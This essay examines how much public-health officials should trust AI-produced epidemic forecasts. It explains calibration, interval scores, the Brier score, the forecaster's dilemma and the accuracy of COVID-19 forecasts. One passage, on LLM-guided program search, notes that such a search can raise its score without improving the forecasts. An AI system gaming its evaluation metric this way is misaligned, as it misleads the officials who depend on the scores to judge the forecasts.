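# How far policymakers should trust AI scientific forecasts: lessons from pandemic models

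## What does it mean to trust a forecast the right amount?

Epidemic forecasters use data on an outbreak so far to estimate how many people will fall ill, enter hospital or die over the coming weeks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has organised influenza forecasts since 2013, and the COVID-19 pandemic led governments to use forecasts regularly. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) lists staffing, school closures and the distribution of medical supplies among the decisions that forecasts can inform. Until recently, human modelling teams built nearly all the models. AI systems now produce forecasts too, sometimes as accurately as the expert teams, but the official who receives one often cannot trace how its inputs led to its numbers. Such a forecast is opaque, and the official still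 has to decide how much weight to give it.

Suppose a city health department must decide this week whether to open a surge ward, because finding the staff takes most of three weeks. The city's hospitals can handle 200 respiratory admissions a week. An AI forecaster (any AI system whose output is a forecast) predicts 180 weekly admissions three weeks from now, with a 95% chance that the number will be between 125 and 260 and roughly a 30% chance that it will exceed 200. If the department opens the ward and the wave stalls, it will have taken nurses away from patients who needed them, but if it waits and the wave grows, patients will end up lying in corridors.

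Those numbers are invented, but Austin, Texas, faced much the same choice. From May 2020 a local team gave the city daily forecasts of hospital demand up to three weeks ahead. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* (Fox, Lachmann and colleagues, 2022) describes how the forecasts contributed to the opening of an overflow site in a convention centre on 9 January 2021. Three days later the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked at 190, against an estimated capacity of 200. The Austin model was a conventional one that simulated people moving from susceptible to infected to recovered, using data on hospital admissions and mobile phone movements. *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response* (Reich and Ray, 2022) attributes part of the model's influence to trust between the modellers and city officials. An AI forecaster may not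 have that kind of relationship with the officials it advises.

### Reading a probabilistic forecast

The forecast in the ward example is probabilistic, meaning that it attaches likelihoods to a range of outcomes. A point forecast would give only the number 180. The range from 125 to 260 is a prediction interval, which should contain the outcome with a stated probability, here 95%. Real intervals can be much wider. In mid-November 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) put national flu admissions for the week ending 28 November at between 8,300 and 34,400, a roughly fourfold range. For respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), another winter infection, CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) gave about 2,000 admissions for the week ending 21 November, with an interval of 1,200 to 3,000.

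Numbers of this kind matter because no outcome can prove a vaguely worded forecast wrong. At a June 2026 panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock complained that experts use phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

A stated probability can be checked, but only over many forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so of 100 events forecast at 70%, about 70 should happen. If the events are independent, chance alone will usually put the count between 61 and 79. A single miss therefore shows almost nothing, and even 100 forecasts give only a rough measure of calibration. Intervals are checked by their coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside them. When Fox and colleagues reviewed the Austin forecasts, the 95% intervals had contained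 92.9% of daily hospital patient counts one week ahead and 87.9% three weeks ahead. The intervals were a little too narrow, and more so at three weeks, the lead time that matters for opening a ward.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose demand exceeds capacity in 10 weeks out of every 100. A forecaster who says "10%" every week, whether in midsummer or in the middle of a wave, is perfectly calibrated but useless to the department, because the forecast never distinguishes a risky week from a safe one. A second forecaster says "60%" in 15 of the weeks and "1%" in the other 85, and demand exceeds capacity in nine of the 15 and one of the 85. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only the second gives the department a reason to act differently in different weeks.

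The second forecaster adds sharpness, which measures how narrow a forecast is, whatever the outcome. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, illustrate sharpness with a simulation of 10,000 occasions. On each occasion, the current state μ is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and forecasts the outcome's distribution given μ. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. The standard calibration check does not distinguish the two forecasters, but the ideal forecaster's 95% interval is 3.9 units wide and the climatological forecaster's is 5.5. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as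 sharp as possible *subject to calibration*. The condition is essential because anyone can produce a narrow interval by leaving out the bad cases.

Comparisons of epidemic forecasts often refer to baselines and ensembles. A baseline is a deliberately simple forecast that a serious model should beat. The baseline that Cramer and colleagues used for COVID-19 deaths took last week's count as its central estimate and based its uncertainty on the size of past weekly changes. In Austin, simple statistical models were highly accurate while the epidemic was stable, but failed when it grew exponentially or fell quickly, which was when someone had to decide about a ward. An ensemble is a forecast made by combining several models, for instance by averaging their numbers at each probability level. The CDC's flu range above comes from an ensemble of 46 forecasts from 36 groups.

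### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People use "trust" for at least three different things here. The most useful way to separate them comes from research on autopilots and industrial control systems, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour. In the ward example, the official's confidence in the forecast is trust, and signing the order to open the ward, or leaving it unsigned, is reliance. Trustworthiness is how well the forecaster's predictions actually perform at the task in hand.

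An official may trust a forecast and still not act on it because there are no nurses to hire. Another may have no faith in the forecast but open the ward because the mayor has promised to. Lee and See list lack of time and effort among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance, so a department that ignored a forecast did not necessarily distrust it. Separating trust from reliance also leaves the decision with a person. On the Harvard Kennedy School panel, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wanted prediction to guide her up to the point of decision and human responsibility to begin there.

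An official's trust in a forecast is calibrated when the official gives the forecast the weight that its reliability in the present circumstances warrants. The forecast's own calibration is a separate matter, measured against outcomes. An official can have well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated forecaster by knowing how far off it tends to be. Lee and See call too much trust "overtrust" and too little "distrust". Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

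Trusting a forecast too much or too little can harm patients. Suppose that in ten separate weeks the forecaster puts the chance of overflow at 10%, and the department keeps the ward shut whenever the chance is that low. If overflow actually follows such forecasts three times in ten, a department that takes them at face value will run out of beds in about three of those weeks, when it expected to in only one. Now suppose the 10% is accurate, but the department remembers an embarrassing miss from last winter and opens the ward every time. In about nine of the ten weeks the extra beds stand empty, and other patients have had their operations postponed to staff them.

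Overtrust can lead to doing too much as well as too little. A department that puts too much faith in an alarming forecast opens wards it does not need, and Fox and colleagues report that their own model tended to project too much demand, particularly at the peaks.

The phrase "in the present circumstances" is important to the definition because a single figure for a model's accuracy doesn't show how its reliability varies by task and over time. Lee and See distinguish trust in a whole system from trust that follows the reliability of its separate functions, and trust in its long-run record from trust that shifts as conditions change. The CDC's flu page gives grounds for both kinds of adjustment. It warns that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes in trend, so an official should rely on them less near a turning point. It also lists more than thirty states and other jurisdictions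 where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported in the latest week, which could weaken forecasts from a model that did well when the data were complete.

### Three kinds of AI forecaster

Lee and See name three kinds of evidence on which people base their trust in a machine: its performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. When a forecast is opaque, people lose most of the evidence about process. How much they lose depends on the kind of AI forecaster, and the kinds differ widely.

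The oldest kind is the trained predictive model. Developers feed it past data, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit. Recent versions, called time series foundation models, learn from large collections of data recorded over time before being applied to an epidemic. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) evaluates them on regional US flu data one to four weeks ahead and describes their role in operational forecasting as still unclear. The researchers released their code and trained models for anyone to download, but this doesn't make the forecasts traceable, because the model files contain long tables of numbers, none of which represents anything an epidemiologist would recognise.

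People can read and check forecasting code written by AI. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that gives a language model a forecasting task, past data and a scoring rule. The language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and a search procedure picks which earlier program to rewrite next, favouring high scores while still trying less explored options. Scores typically stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs. The resulting programs are ordinary Python, and the researchers checked by hand that those meant to combine two existing methods contained relevant parts of both. One successful hybrid joined a model of disease spread to a statistical model of recent trends, a design that an epidemiologist can follow and dispute.

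Their COVID-19 test was retrospective, meaning they ran the programs on a past season whose outcomes were already available. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues then ran a prospective test, recording forecasts through the 2025–26 season before the outcomes were known (*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, 2026). An ensemble of the machine-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles of human-built models.

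Martinson and colleagues call such code transparent, and it does show what the program computes. But it does not show why this program deserves more trust than the hundreds the search discarded, beyond the fact that it scored better on past data, and a search can find ways to raise a score without improving the forecasts. Martinson and colleagues found that whether they prevented this depended on their choice of error measure. Most officials also do not read Python, so the forecast is opaque to them until somebody they trust has read the code.

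When a language model outputs probabilities directly, there may be no forecasting program to read. Someone describes the situation in words and the model returns a number. *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* presents PandemicLLM, a system that treats the spread of a disease as a text-reasoning problem so that it can use non-numerical information. Other language models answer general questions about future events, and a project called ForecastBench compares them with "superforecasters", the people with the best records in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments. Such a model will usually give reasons if asked, and they may be good ones, but they are also output from the model and may not describe what produced the number. An official can dispute the reasons but can't trace the judgement step by step, as one can with a program.

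All three kinds can still earn trust through performance. Gneiting and colleagues adopt the statistician Philip Dawid's principle that one should assess forecasts only by comparing them with outcomes, regardless of where the forecasts came from. Whether a good record is enough when nobody can see the process is a separate question. But without a record, an official who cannot inspect the process has very little basis for deciding how far to trust the forecast.

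### Forecast hubs

In epidemic forecasting, that record comes mostly from forecast hubs, which collect forecasts from many teams in one format, combine them and score them. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine at FluSight, the CDC's flu hub. In the 2023–24 season, teams submitted files every Wednesday for 53 locations, covering the previous week, the current one and the three after it. The files go into a public, time-stamped archive, so nobody can improve a forecast afterwards without it being noticed. The hub combines the submissions into an ensemble, which the CDC publishes and regional bodies pass on. For example, ACCIDDA, a modelling centre for the US Atlantic coast, puts the latest hub ensembles into a situation report alongside each state's hospital admissions. Reich and Ray,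 who direct the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, see this as a way to serve places without their own modelling group, though with forecasts less tailored than Austin's.

According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the CDC's director occasionally cited the hub's forecasts in public briefings, but in December 2021 the agency stopped communicating its forecasts of COVID-19 cases because their reliability was low. Dropping forecasts of a quantity that had been predicted poorly is roughly what calibrated trust looks like in an institution.

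Epidemics are a good test case for AI forecasters because few other fields have so many forecasts that teams recorded in advance, that anyone can score publicly, and that informed real decisions. (Scenario projections, which describe what would happen *if* certain assumptions held, are harder to score and need separate treatment.) Cramer and colleagues alone assessed 556,050 predictions of COVID-19 deaths from 28 models. That number somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence because, as Cramer and colleagues acknowledge, forecast errors are correlated across neighbouring weeks and states. The predictions also all come from 79 weeks of one pandemic in one country, with only a few large waves in which to test whether a model could predict a turning point.

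## How is a forecast scored once the outcome is known?

A hub stores each forecast, and a few weeks later hospitals or health departments report what happened. Scoring compares the two to measure the forecast's error. If a model's point forecast was 180 admissions and there were 230, it was off by 50. A score for a probabilistic forecast must also account for the stated uncertainty, because 230 is far outside a predicted range of 170 to 190 but within a range of 125 to 260.

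Epidemic forecasters mostly use the weighted interval score (WIS), on which lower scores are better. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works for the kind of forecast that the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collects.

### The weighted interval score

The WIS is built from scores for single prediction intervals. Let l and u be the lower and upper ends of an interval, y the outcome, and α the probability that the interval leaves out, so that α is 0.05 for a 95% interval and 0.5 for a 50% interval. Then:

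interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

The first term of the interval score is the interval's width, which counts wherever the outcome falls. The second is a penalty for missing, which is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. Otherwise, the penalty is 2/α points for each admission beyond the end of the interval, where α is the probability the forecaster gave to a miss. This comes to 40 points per admission for a 95% interval and 4 for a 50% interval, because the penalty is larger when the forecaster considered a miss less likely.

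The multiplier also removes the incentive for forecasters to report an interval wider or narrower than they believe is right. Raising the upper end by one admission adds 1 to the width but reduces the penalty by 2/α whenever the outcome lies beyond it. This improves the average score only while the chance of such an outcome is above α/2. For a 95% interval, α/2 is 2.5%, which is the chance that the outcome is supposed to have of exceeding the upper end. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters can do no better, on average, than to report what they believe.

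The WIS combines K intervals with the median forecast, m:

WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + sum over all intervals of (α/2) × interval score ] ÷ (K + ½)

Multiplying each interval's score by α/2 cancels the 2/α in the penalty, so each admission by which the outcome misses an interval adds the same amount, whichever interval it is. The width of a 95% interval also counts for much less than the width of a 50% interval. Dividing by K + ½ keeps the result in the units of the forecast, such as admissions or deaths. If the forecaster gives only a median, the WIS is the absolute error |y − m|. The COVID-19 hub used 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%.

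Suppose two forecasters each predict a median of 100 admissions. Forecaster A is cautious, with a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 95% interval of 50 to 150. Forecaster B is confident, with a 50% interval of 95 to 105 and a 95% interval of 90 to 110. If 130 patients are admitted, A's median term is ½ × 30 = 15. A's 50% interval is 40 wide and the outcome is 10 above its upper end, so it scores 40 + 4 × 10 = 80, which the weight of 0.25 reduces to 20. The 95% interval is 100 wide and contains the outcome, so it adds 0.025 × 100 = 2.5. The total is 37.5, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 15.0. The same steps give B a WIS of 25.2.

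The WIS also splits into three parts. Dispersion comes from the widths of the intervals, underprediction from outcomes above the median or above an interval, and overprediction from outcomes below the median or below an interval. Both outcomes in the example lie above the median, so overprediction is zero in both cases.

| Outcome | Forecaster | Dispersion | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
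| 130 | A (cautious) | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 130 | B (confident) | 1.2 | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| 102 | A (cautious) | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| 102 | B (confident) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

B beats A by 3.8 points when the outcome is 102 and loses by 10.2 when it is 130. If these were the only two possible outcomes, B would score better on average only if 102 occurred more than about 73% of the time. An official can therefore learn little from a few quiet weeks about which forecaster to prefer.

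The split helps modellers find out what went wrong, but a large underprediction component does not prove bias. Even a well-calibrated forecaster can have unequal amounts of under- and overprediction, as Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, a guide to widely used scoring software.

### Why coverage is reported as well

Suppose the outcome is 102 in 80 weeks out of 100 and 130 in the other 20. B's average WIS is 6.3, which is better than A's 7.3. But B's 95% intervals miss the outcome in 20 weeks, when they should miss in about five. In all 20, the outcome is above the top of the interval, which should happen only 2.5% of the time, so an official who planned for the top would be underprepared eight times as often as expected. A's intervals are too wide, since its 50% intervals contain the outcome in 80 weeks instead of about 50. The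 WIS ranks the two forecasters, but officials need to check coverage to see whether the intervals contain the outcome as often as they should.

Real models can also score well with intervals that are too wide or too narrow. Bracher and colleagues compared two flu models from the 2016–17 season and found that the one with the better WIS had 80% intervals that contained every outcome. Cramer and colleagues assessed a COVID-19 model whose 95% intervals contained only 52% of outcomes, yet its WIS was 25% lower than the baseline's after adjustment for which forecasts it made.

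Coverage also has weaknesses. It counts a miss by one admission the same as a miss by a thousand. Because it is an average, intervals that are too wide in calm weeks and too narrow during waves can still have exactly 95% coverage overall.

Researchers disagree about how severely a score should penalise a confident miss. The main alternative to the WIS is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and becomes extremely bad as that probability approaches zero. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the beds a hospital will need, one centred on 60 with a wide spread and one centred on 80 with a narrower spread, when the hospital ends up needing 190. The first gets the better logarithmic score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability, but the second gets the better WIS because its numbers were closer to 190. Bracher and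 colleagues think the second was arguably more useful, since a hospital preparing for the pessimistic case (the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded) would have had 128 beds ready, compared with 118 under the first.

Bosse and colleagues also use hospital beds as their example, but they suggest that a planner who would rather be too cautious than too confident may prefer the logarithmic score. The disagreement is about what the score is for. The WIS measures how far off the numbers were, while the logarithmic score gives forecasters a stronger reason not to rule out disasters. Hubs have a practical reason to choose the WIS, because calculating a logarithmic score from a list of intervals requires guessing the shape of the forecast beyond them.

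### Comparing models that made different forecasts

A WIS of 15 can't be judged good or bad without knowing what was being forecast. It would be excellent for a large state in January but terrible for a small one in July. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) uses the WIS to score AI forecasting systems on many kinds of numerical questions, so it compares systems only within each question and never averages raw scores across questions.

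Missing forecasts make the problem worse. Suppose half the weeks are calm and half fall in a wave. The baseline has an average WIS of 10 in calm weeks and 50 in the wave. Model Q averages 6 and 30. Model P forecasts only the calm weeks and averages 9. On raw averages, P (9) looks twice as good as Q (18), although Q did better on average over the weeks that both forecast.

Relative WIS corrects for this. For each pair of models, the evaluator takes only the forecasts that both made and divides one model's mean WIS by the other's. Here the ratio is 9/6 = 1.5 for P against Q, 0.9 for P against the baseline and 0.6 for Q against the baseline. The evaluator then multiplies each model's three ratios, including a 1 for the comparison with itself, and takes the cube root (the geometric mean). This gives 1.11 for P, 0.74 for Q and 1.23 for the baseline. Dividing by the baseline's figure gives a relative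 WIS of 0.90 for P and 0.60 for Q, so P had 10% less error than the baseline and Q had 40% less.

In this simple example, comparing each model directly with the baseline would have given the same answer. The other comparisons matter when a model covered weeks in which the baseline was unusually easy to beat.

No ratio can show how P would have done in the wave. If its team submitted no forecasts then because the model fails when admissions rise, a relative WIS of 0.90 makes the model look better than it is. Evaluators reduce this problem by setting a minimum number of forecasts. Bosse and colleagues advise comparing only models that made at least half of the forecasts. Cramer and colleagues required submissions in at least 60% of weeks, but acknowledged that such rules may exclude valuable approaches.

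Relative WIS also depends on the baseline. In *EpiFlow*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested whether measurements of virus in wastewater improve forecasts of hospital admissions in Virginia. Their baseline was ARIMA, a standard statistical model that extrapolates from a series' own past. A relative WIS of 0.9 against ARIMA is a different achievement from 0.9 against a baseline that assumes next week will be like this week, so officials need to know which baseline a developer chose.

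### Small places and early growth

The WIS is measured in people, so places and weeks with many patients dominate any average. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. For two-week forecasts of COVID-19 cases in Europe, their fitted relationship implies that a forecast of 100,000 cases typically has a WIS about 3,000 times that of a forecast of 10 cases.

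One proposal is to take the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring, which turns absolute errors into relative ones. Suppose a city has 100 hospital admissions a week and the number doubles to 200. One forecaster predicted no growth (100) and another predicted two doublings (400). Their errors are 100 and 200 admissions, so the forecaster who missed the growth scores better. On a log scale the errors are equal, because each forecaster was wrong by a factor of two. Epidemics grow by multiplication, so an error on the log scale is the error in the predicted growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. After the transformation, typical scores for forecasts of 10 and 100,000 cases differed only by a factor of about two.

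Bracher and colleagues had defended the ordinary scale by arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, since more lives are at stake. That is a good reason to use the ordinary scale when a national agency is distributing a fixed stock of supplies. It is a weaker reason for early warning, where the serious mistake is to miss an upswing while the numbers are still low, because that mistake barely affects the score on the ordinary scale.

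The choice of scale can change which model looks best. In the European data, models usually ranked similarly on both scales for any single forecast, but their rankings differed noticeably between scales once Bosse and colleagues averaged scores over many places and weeks. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales.

Scoring forecasts on a log scale is a problem when the data include zeros, which have no logarithm. The usual remedy is to add 1 to every number first. The size of the addition matters, because the smallest places received the most weight when 0.001 was added instead. Evaluators also have to transform the data before scoring. Taking the logarithm of a finished score makes it improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, a forecaster who understated the true spread by 10% then scored best.

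### Scoring yes-or-no questions

Officials often need the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether admissions will exceed 200. The Brier score for such forecasts is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A forecast that gives a 30% chance of admissions exceeding 200 gets a Brier score of 0.49 if they do and 0.09 if they do not. Lower is again better. The WIS approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which is the sum of the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

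The Brier score splits into three parts. Group the forecasts by their stated probability. For each group, let w be its share of all forecasts, p the stated probability and q how often the event actually happened, and let ȳ be how often it happened overall. Then:

Brier score = sum of w(p − q)² − sum of w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) breaks down the average squared error in two steps. Within a group of forecasts that all state probability p, if the event occurs with frequency q, the average squared error is (p − q)² plus q(1 − q). The first term is the error in the stated probability, and the second is the variation that remains even when the probability is right. Averaged over the groups, the second term equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the variance of the groups' frequencies around ȳ, the overall frequency of the event.

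The first part of the score measures miscalibration, which researchers often call "reliability" even though a high value is bad. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates risky weeks from safe ones, and higher resolution lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the events, so it is the same for every forecaster.

In the earlier example, a department's hospitals overflow in 10 weeks out of 100, and two forecasters are both calibrated. One gives a 10% chance of overflow every week, while the other gives 60% in 15 of the weeks and 1% in the other 85. A third forecaster picks out the same 15 weeks as the second but gives 95% instead of 60%.

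| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% or 1% | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.090 | 0.046 |
| 95% or 1% | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.090 | 0.064 |

The third forecaster's predictions contain as much information as the second's, but its probabilities are too extreme. An official with access to its record could correct this by reading "95%" as 60%. The same approach would not help the first forecaster, because its predictions contain no information.

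A low Brier score can mislead. If overflow happens in one week out of 100, a forecaster who always gives 1% scores 0.0099, which looks excellent even though the forecast uses no information about any particular week. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on prediction-market questions, compares each model with a forecast that uses only the overall frequency of events.

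Splitting a score into components requires many forecasts. If a language model gives 37% once and 41% once, neither figure can be checked alone, so evaluators have to pool nearby probabilities, and the result can depend on how they do it. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) offers a method that avoids arbitrary groups and never produces negative components, which would be meaningless.

### Revised data and shared errors

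All these formulas treat the outcome as a known number, but health departments revise their counts. Suppose a department first reports 102 admissions, then raises the figure to 130 when late records arrive. In the first example, this revision would turn forecaster B from the clear winner into the clear loser.

Reported figures can be revised, so evaluators have to decide which version to score forecasts against. Cramer and colleagues used the data as they stood on 16 November 2021 and left out numbers first published in the previous two weeks. They also dropped 11 cases in which corrections had produced a negative number of weekly deaths. Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of observations from their European study, most of which the hub had marked as anomalies. Such exclusions are reasonable for comparing models, but officials have to act on the first, unrevised figures, so scores based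 on cleaned data may overstate how useful the forecasts would have been at the time.

A large number of scores can also give false confidence. One week's submission for 50 states and four horizons produces 200 scores, and if the model didn't account for a new variant, most of them will be bad for the same reason. Standard significance tests assume independent observations, so they make it too easy to conclude that one model is better than another. Bosse and colleagues suggest averaging the scores of all forecasts made on the same date before testing, which reduces the 200 scores to one. Scores from different dates within a wave are still related, so good scores on twenty dates in one wave are closer to one independent success than to twenty.

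### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging epidemic models only on the weeks that mattered most can favor the wrong model. Suppose an alarmist gives a 90% chance of overflow every week, while the forecaster in the overflow example gives either 60% or 1%. Over all 100 weeks, the alarmist's Brier score is 0.73, far worse than the forecaster's 0.046. But in the 10 weeks when the hospitals overflowed, the alarmist scores better, with 0.01 against the forecaster's 0.24.

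In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem and showed that it affects even a perfect forecaster. In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know and a part that is pure chance. The perfect forecaster reports the knowable part, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Over 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the perfect forecaster's average error is 1.35 and the extremist's is 1.16. Chance has usually helped push these outcomes up, so an honest forecast will tend to be too low.

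The public often scrutinises forecasts only after a disaster. A forecaster who expects this has good reason to predict disasters constantly. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists.

The dilemma already affects comparisons between AI and conventional weather models. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model predicted about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred and missed 47% of the real ones. Aurora, one of the AI models, predicted only 0.38 times as many as occurred and missed 73%, but 29% of its predictions were false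 alarms, compared with 65% for the physics-based model. The physics-based model generally came first when the researchers scored only the cases where a record was broken, but the AI models beat it at longer lead times when the score also counted false alarms.

Neither ranking is neutral, because the second score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, the opposite of what someone more worried about misses would want. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in calibration.

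People who evaluate epidemic forecasts face the same difficulty at turning points. Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only the weeks when a trend changed may reward models that regularly predict changes that never come. Adiga and colleagues sort weeks into surges, plateaus and declines and report results for each phase. This helps because a model that always predicts a surge will do badly during plateaus and declines.

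Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping weeks by the forecast instead of the outcome. A department would count how many weeks overflowed among those in which a model gave at least a 50% chance of overflow, then do the same for the weeks in which it gave less than 5%. These checks would show whether the model overstates or understates the risk, and they group the weeks using only what the department knew when it had to decide about the ward.

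## How accurate were pandemic forecasts?

In the United States, forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were fairly accurate a few weeks ahead, but forecasts of cases were often no better than assuming that next week would be like this week. Researchers scored both sets of forecasts, which came from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, using the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalizes predicted ranges that are wide or miss the outcome, and interval coverage, which measures how often outcomes fall within those ranges. The difference suggests that officials should be more careful with forecasts of cases than with forecasts of deaths.

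### Deaths

Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The forecasts covered 55 locations: the 50 states, the District of Columbia, three territories and the country as a whole. Of the 27 models compared with a baseline that assumed no change, 18 beat it, so an official who picked one at random had a one-in-three chance of doing no better than the baseline. The hub's ensemble was the most accurate, with 39% less error than the baseline (a relative WIS of 0.61). The least accurate model had more than three times the baseline's error (a relative WIS of 3.17).

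The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of outcomes. Only two other models reached 90%, and one model's intervals contained just 31%.

A model's average score was also a poor guide to how accurate any single forecast would be. Every model made the best forecast for some combinations of place and week, and different models led in different phases of the pandemic. Only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location, and its error was 60% lower than the baseline's in New York but only 10% lower in Vermont. Extra data did not guarantee greater accuracy, since three of the seven best individual models used only counts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths.

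A department that needs three weeks to staff a ward depends on longer-range forecasts, and four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. But they were a bigger improvement on the baseline, which assumed that nothing would change. The baseline's average weighted interval score (WIS), a measure of forecast error, rose by about 96%, from 35.8 deaths at one week to 70.1 at four. Eleven models had a lower average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead.

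Two teams forecast as far as 20 weeks ahead for every state. Their average error, measured by the weighted interval score, was 2.9 to 4 times as high at 20 weeks as at one week. Underprediction accounted for the largest part of the increase, which suggests that the models underestimated the chance of a new wave.

### Cases

Case forecasts could have been more useful than death forecasts, because an infection usually shows up in the case count well before it could show up in the death count. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored 9.7 million case forecasts from July 2020 to December 2021, about 9.4 million of them for individual counties. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at the state level, and eleven did nationally. Most teams did worse relative to the baseline in places with fewer people, so the forecasts most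 relevant to local decisions were generally the weakest.

The intervals were also too narrow. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale. The table compares the results of Cramer and colleagues with those of Lopez and colleagues.

| | Deaths | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Models that beat the baseline at state level | 18 of 27 | 7 of 22 |
| Models whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes | 3 | 1 (at every scale) |
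| Lowest coverage of any model's 95% intervals | 31% | 23% |

The CDC first posted the hub's ensemble forecasts of cases on its website on 6 August 2020, and evaluators tracked their coverage in real time. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes in states and territories, even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again as cases grew in the Delta wave of 2021 and in the Omicron wave that winter. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. The last set it posted had the worst (highest) WIS of the whole period, and in most locations the number of cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon from one to four weeks.

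Lopez and colleagues found that the ensemble had a better weighted interval score (WIS) than the baseline in every phase of the epidemic, including when cases were rising, which was an argument for continuing to publish. An official who ignored the ensemble and assumed no change would probably have done worse. But the forecasts were badly overconfident when it mattered. During the growth phases, more than half of the outcomes fell outside the 95% interval, and the models' forecasts were mostly too low.

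The CDC was right to stop publishing the forecasts, but the first clear failure came 13 months earlier. Scoring forecasts in real time protects the people who use them only if somebody acts on the scores. An agency could decide in advance how far coverage can fall before the agency withdraws a forecast or adds a prominent warning.

### Why deaths were easier to predict

Lopez and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the fact that deaths follow cases, so the case count helps predict future deaths. Suppose 1% of people with a reported case die, typically about three weeks after the report. If a state reported 20,000 cases last week, a forecaster can expect about 200 deaths from that group. New infections will barely affect the number of deaths over those three weeks. Of the 28 death models, 24 used case data.

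Case forecasters had no comparable early signal in ordinary public health data. Plank, Young and colleagues (2026) assumed an average of about six days between a coronavirus infection and its report when they modelled New Zealand's 2025 winter in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*. If the delay was similar in the United States, most of the people in the case count two weeks after a forecast had not yet caught the virus when the teams made it. The teams had to predict transmission itself, which depended on new variants, new restrictions and how people would behave.

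The US evaluation of death forecasts ended in October 2021, before Omicron, while the evaluation of case forecasts included the start of the Omicron wave. Omicron made cases harder to forecast, but it cannot explain the whole difference in accuracy, because the case forecasts had already failed in the winter of 2020, which both evaluations covered.

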